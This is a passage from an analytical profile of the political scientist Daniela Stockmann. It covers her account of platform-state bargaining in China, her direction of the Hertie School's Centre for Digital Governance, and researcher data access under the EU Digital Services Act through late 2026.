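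The legal scholar Angela Zhang gives a more hierarchical account of how China enforces its antitrust, data and labour rules. She describes a pyramid with the top leadership above the regulators and the regulators above the firms. Regulators tend to go easy on companies while the leaders favour growth, then crack down hard when those priorities change. The sociologist Ya-Wen Lei calls China's technological development a "gilded cage", in which prosperity comes with tight control. Stockmann and Luo consider both accounts compatible with their own and say that they themselves pay more attention to what firms and users can do.

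Events since 2020 support Zhang's emphasis on the top. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate that runs Alipay and Sesame Credit, and a wider antitrust campaign against technology companies followed. Alibaba's partnership with the state in social credit and its success in resisting data sharing did not protect Ant.

This doesn't refute popular corporatism, since Stockmann and Luo accept that the state can always impose its will but say it often chooses not to. They cite the Covid-19 pandemic as a time when the state may rely on top-down control. But if firms can bargain only while the leadership permits it, the theory needs to explain when that permission will end. Zhang's model addresses that question more directly. The most plausible combination of the two is that platforms bargain over how officials carry out a policy but have much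 less influence once the top leaders take an interest.

### Evidence from before the crackdown

Most of the book's evidence, including the manager interviews and the CIS 2018, predates these events. The zero-Covid policy made it hard for Stockmann and Luo to update their findings, although they held background conversations with three current and former Alibaba employees in 2022. Users who trusted the government and its corporate partners in 2018 may have felt differently after long lockdowns and the campaign against Alibaba. In spring 2025, the party and the State Council also issued new social credit guidance, which *The Future of a Smart Society with Chinese Marxist-Leninist Characteristics* (2025) calls the first major high-level statement on the subject since 2014.

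New surveys are unlikely to fill the gap. Stockmann told Hendrix that the surveys still running in China are mostly online and can't include political questions. That may be slightly too pessimistic. *From Hierarchy to Competition*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, uses three waves of the Chinese Social Survey to compare political trust before and after the pandemic. Researchers could perhaps update some findings on trust, but not connect them with detailed questions about censorship and political talk online.

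The authors respond to the problem of age by arguing that the underlying need for balance remains. Stockmann said in January 2026 that periods of loosening and tightening still alternate under Xi, though within a narrower range than under Hu. She thought she saw a little more opening in response to economic pressure, but considered it possible that an insecure leadership would move towards full command and control.

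Luo saw the same partnership forming in artificial intelligence, where state funds support selected companies much as they once supported internet firms. She worried about Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore and agreed to a sale to Meta for about two billion dollars. The Chinese government was reviewing the deal, and Luo feared that it would respond to such departures with stricter controls. Here the threat to leave came from a company's owners, for whom leaving may be more realistic than it is for WeChat's users.

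### Can other governments copy the model?

Stockmann and Luo believe that any authoritarian state could use popular corporatism, with American platforms as well as Chinese ones, but it would have to meet demanding conditions. Stockmann told Hendrix that the model is very expensive, because a government must have enough money to become a client that companies want to keep. The government must also accept that the state should invest in and steer economic development, an idea with more support in East Asia than in the United States.

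She and Luo have looked briefly at Vietnam and Singapore, where they found some use of financial incentives in exchange for services. They have found little evidence of the whole model operating outside China, even though the Chinese government promotes its technology companies abroad through its Digital Silk Road programme.

Other governments have shown more interest in China's controls. Iran announced plans for a separate national internet in 2012, and Russia moved towards a firewall in 2019. By Stockmann and Luo's reasoning, a government that builds a firewall but can't pay for capable domestic platforms will get censorship without the economic growth that helps make it tolerable.

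## The Centre for Digital Governance, policy advice and views on European regulation (2017 to 2026)

Stockmann turned increasingly to European regulation after moving to Berlin, and her job title changed. An older biography, Coursalytics' *Daniela Stockmann*, gives her first title at the Hertie School as Professor of Digital Politics and Media. By April 2023, when she co-wrote a policy brief on platform law, she was Professor of Digital Governance. The exact date of the change is unclear.

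At the end of August 2023, the Hertie School announced Stockmann as the new director of its Centre for Digital Governance (*Daniela Stockmann appointed new Director*, 2023). She succeeded Gerhard Hammerschmid, a professor of public and financial management who had led the centre since the school founded it in 2019. She probably still holds the post, since the Hertie School listed her as director in April 2026 and Columbia World Projects, the centre's partner at Columbia University, did so that June.

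### The centre under Stockmann

The centre studies how governments use digital technology, how to regulate digital services (especially platforms), and how digitalization affects society, with a focus on artificial intelligence. Hammerschmid has remained prominent in the first area. He was academic director of the Initiative for an Effective State, a cross-party project to reform German public administration. The centre coordinated the project, which published its final report in July 2025. The Hertie School's *Annual Report 2024 2025* credits the project with influencing the new federal government's coalition agreement. The parties signed that agreement in May 2025, so any influence must have come from earlier versions of the recommendations.

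Stockmann is one of the four people on the team of Digital Governance for Democratic Renewal, a project that the centre and Columbia World Projects launched in September 2023 with money from the Knight Foundation, an American funder. At the project's first meetings, which ran until May 2024, more than 80 experts discussed how to put the EU's new platform laws into practice and what the United States could adapt from them.

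That second aim became harder to achieve. At the project's conference in October 2025, participants asked how to regulate platforms when American political leaders seem increasingly aligned with the companies, according to Das, Piddo and Ancel. From March to October 2026, a new working group examined which tools for regulating digital markets remain usable in this situation. The centre also works with ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression organization, on enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms.

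The Knight Foundation has provided the main outside funding connected with Stockmann since her European grant ended in 2019. Her public biographies list no later individual grant.

According to IPIE, she has also advised the Dutch foreign ministry and German President Frank-Walter Steinmeier, the latter during his 2018 visit to China and again in 2021 on social media governance. Her re:publica biography also lists policymakers in the United States. These biographies do not describe her advice, so its influence is impossible to judge. The German president's role is also largely ceremonial and does not include writing platform law.

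### Why researchers want the data

Stockmann's main academic article on this subject, "Tech Companies and the Public Interest", is about the state's role in governing social media platforms. It fills the first fifteen pages of a January 2023 issue of *Information, Communication & Society* and seems to introduce the special issue of almost the same name that appears in the Hertie School's *Publications*.

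She applied this interest to the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's 2022 law on the duties of online platforms. In *Implementing Data Access of the Digital Services Act*, Darius and Stockmann (2023) call the European approach "process-based". The law requires platforms to set up procedures, such as a way for users to complain, and to explain how their algorithms recommend content. The largest platforms must also assess the risks they pose to society and pay for independent audits. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its global turnover.

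A company can follow a procedure without reducing any harm, and outsiders can't easily tell because the company holds the data. Darius and Stockmann therefore regarded researchers' access to data as perhaps the law's most powerful oversight tool. They expected auditors mainly to check that a company had introduced the procedures it announced, whereas researchers could study what happens to users.

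They also cite a poll from a Hertie School workshop in February 2021, which asked 82 experts to name the most powerful way to enforce oversight. Data access received 35 votes, audits 25, fines 9 and risk assessments 5. This is weak evidence because the school had invited the participants, and any researchers among them had an interest in obtaining the data.

Darius and Stockmann made three recommendations about the national regulators who share enforcement with the Commission. First, regulators should employ enough people to read and use the resulting research. Second, they should respond quickly, and governments should set them up in good time, since 22 of 27 member states had missed the deadline for naming authorities under an earlier law on terrorist content. Third, every country needs a capable regulator so that companies can't move to the country with the most lenient one, and Ireland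 needs an especially strong one because most large platforms have their European headquarters there. Stockmann called the new law "an important step forward" in a Hertie School announcement, but said it would be effective only if the national bodies had adequate resources.

The need for a legal right became more obvious as companies withdrew the access they had offered voluntarily. Twitter, now X, ended its free data service for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

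Stockmann took up the subject again in 2025 on a panel at the re:publica conference. The organizers argued for wider access to social media data in their description, *How to Protect Democracy in the Digital Age*. They wrote that society understands little of what happens on social media, and that researchers who can examine the data can hold platforms to account for their influence on public information. They added that researchers have to work with regulators and protect users' privacy to do this.

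### What the law requires

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to obtain data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
| Examples | Public posts and comments | Results of a platform's internal tests, user profiling |
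| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at non-profit organizations | "Vetted" researchers at a research institution |
| Who decides | The platform | A national regulator, usually Ireland's |

Under either route, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure, as Ireland's media regulator explains in *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The data must also be necessary for studying "systemic risks" in the EU, a term that covers illegal content and threats to elections, fundamental rights and children. The European Commission (2025) adds that vetted researchers must commit to publishing their results free of charge.

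While the detailed rules were being drafted, platforms argued that their data were too sensitive to entrust to researchers. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the personal data of Facebook users, gives this objection some force. Darius and Stockmann propose matching the safeguards to the sensitivity of the data. Researchers could download less sensitive material, but would have to analyse the most sensitive in a secure environment under constant monitoring. This is a reasonable compromise, but each safeguard makes an application harder to complete.

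### Access in late 2026

The detailed rules on access to non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Stronger enforcement of the Digital Services Act through data access* (2025). Two days later, Columbia Global's *Why Access to Data Is Key to Democratic Resilience* (2025) announced a report from Stockmann's project with Columbia, which drew on more than 120 experts. The report recommends secure shared data infrastructure, common standards for researchers and closer ties between researchers and regulators. Its summary, reproduced by The Living Library, urges funders, regulators and researchers to put these in place within six to twelve months.

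Progress was slower than that. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). A Commission official said at the time that nobody had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). In September the researcher Katrin Weller told a conference in Hamburg that regulators had still not approved any application for non-public data (summarized in Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

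One rejected team described its experience in the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). The researchers applied for TikTok data through the Dutch regulator on the day the application portal opened, and received the Irish regulator's decision in February 2026. The application failed on five of seven points, including proof of the team's independence from commercial interests. Two of the researchers had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure, so inexperience does not fully explain the result.

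Their case partly supports the 2023 policy brief. Ireland did become the gatekeeper, as Darius and Stockmann expected, but the decision took about 80 working days, the period the rules provide for. A better-staffed regulator might have helped the team write a stronger application, but the rules themselves also make the process slow and demanding. Researchers must apply separately for each platform they want to compare. They must also request specific data without knowing what a company collects, a problem that *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* identifies. The law requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller has so far found these superficial.

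Access to public data is further along but uneven. Democracy Reporting International (2025) found that YouTube lets approved researchers collect data automatically, while LinkedIn explains very little about what it offers. The Commission has started several proceedings over public data, and has issued a decision against X and fined it.

So far, other parts of the law have produced more visible results than access to non-public data. The Commission has fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress 550 million euros over illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes an auditor who rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing to check ages across its site and, for the second year running, rated it non-compliant on protecting minors. The auditor went further than Darius and Stockmann had expected, although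 Pornhub has not changed its policy. Scott and Jahangir also caution that the risk reports and audits don't establish whether companies keep users safe. Independent researchers could help answer that question, so the delay in giving them access to non-public data weakens the whole system of oversight.

### Does Europe have a digital vision?

In her January 2026 interview with Hendrix, Stockmann made the more basic criticism that European policymakers haven't explained how the EU's many digital laws fit together or what kind of democracy they should lead to. She accepted that the laws have advantages but said, "I don't see the vision." She thinks the Chinese Communist Party is much better at presenting one. Its "China Dream" offers citizens a digitally advanced country in which they can pursue their own goals as long as politics remains stable.

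The comparison is a little unfair to Europe, because a ruling party can present a single vision more easily when nobody is allowed to campaign for a different one. Stockmann recognizes that the Chinese vision is neither liberal nor democratic. She wants a positive democratic alternative, and most of the alternatives she has found are decentralized.

Her example was Eurosky, a project launched at a Franco-German summit in Berlin on digital sovereignty, the idea that Europe should control its own digital technology. Eurosky aims to connect Bluesky, Mastodon and other smaller social networks so that their users can communicate with one another. Earlier in the interview, she had said that people stay on WhatsApp because their friends are there. If networks were connected, users could leave one without losing their contacts, and their threat to leave would carry more weight than it does on WeChat.

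However, Stockmann was unsure about the other half of the idea, building a European network separate from American ones. This resembles China's approach to digital sovereignty, and she doubted whether she wanted to promote a more fragmented internet. The two halves can be separated, because connected networks can cross borders and would fragment the internet only if governments or companies closed them to outsiders.

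Decentralization also complicates her work on data access. Article 40 applies only to services with at least 45 million users in the EU. If people moved from one huge platform to many small ones, researchers could lose their legal right to the data, even if open networks made public posts easier to collect.

Defenders of the European approach can reply that the laws already contain a vision. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, argues that a vision from ten years ago has since taken concrete shape, and cites the EU's AI Act as one example. An article in Tech Policy Press points out that researchers who meet the criteria now have a right to platform data and no longer depend on a platform's goodwill. The best version of this reply is that a democratic government should protect its citizens' rights and make powerful companies answerable, then let people decide what to build, rather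 than choose one digital future for them.

This is a good answer to the demand for a European counterpart to the China Dream. It is less convincing as a defence of how the laws work in practice, since a right to data provides little accountability when no vetted researcher has yet been able to use it. It also leaves open how public institutions could help better platforms to develop. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly argues that the EU's focus on competitiveness and on constraining large companies has sidelined democracy-oriented technology projects. Stockmann's own proposal is still a sketch, and she has not explained who would fund a network of small platforms or moderate its content.

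### Statements on artificial intelligence

Stockmann has said very little about AI. When she became director in 2023, she listed "the galloping progress of artificial intelligence", election manipulation and monopoly power among the developments that increasingly concerned observers. She did not explain what worried them or say whether she shared their concern about AI, though she called for a critical look at current policies.

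In the 2026 interview, she named the AI Act as one of the laws that she said together lack a vision. When the conversation turned to AI in China, she invited Ting Luo to answer because Luo's recent work focuses on it, so the comparison between China's AI and internet policies is Luo's. Stockmann does not appear to have made any public statement on AI alignment or catastrophic risk from AI.

Her work on the DSA is nevertheless becoming relevant to AI companies. Darius and Stockmann argued that legislators kept the law's wording vague so that regulators could adapt it to new technology. The law has no category for AI services, so in 2026 the Commission adapted it by designating ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* gives the end of December 2026 as the deadline for meeting the additional duties, which include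 giving researchers access to data.
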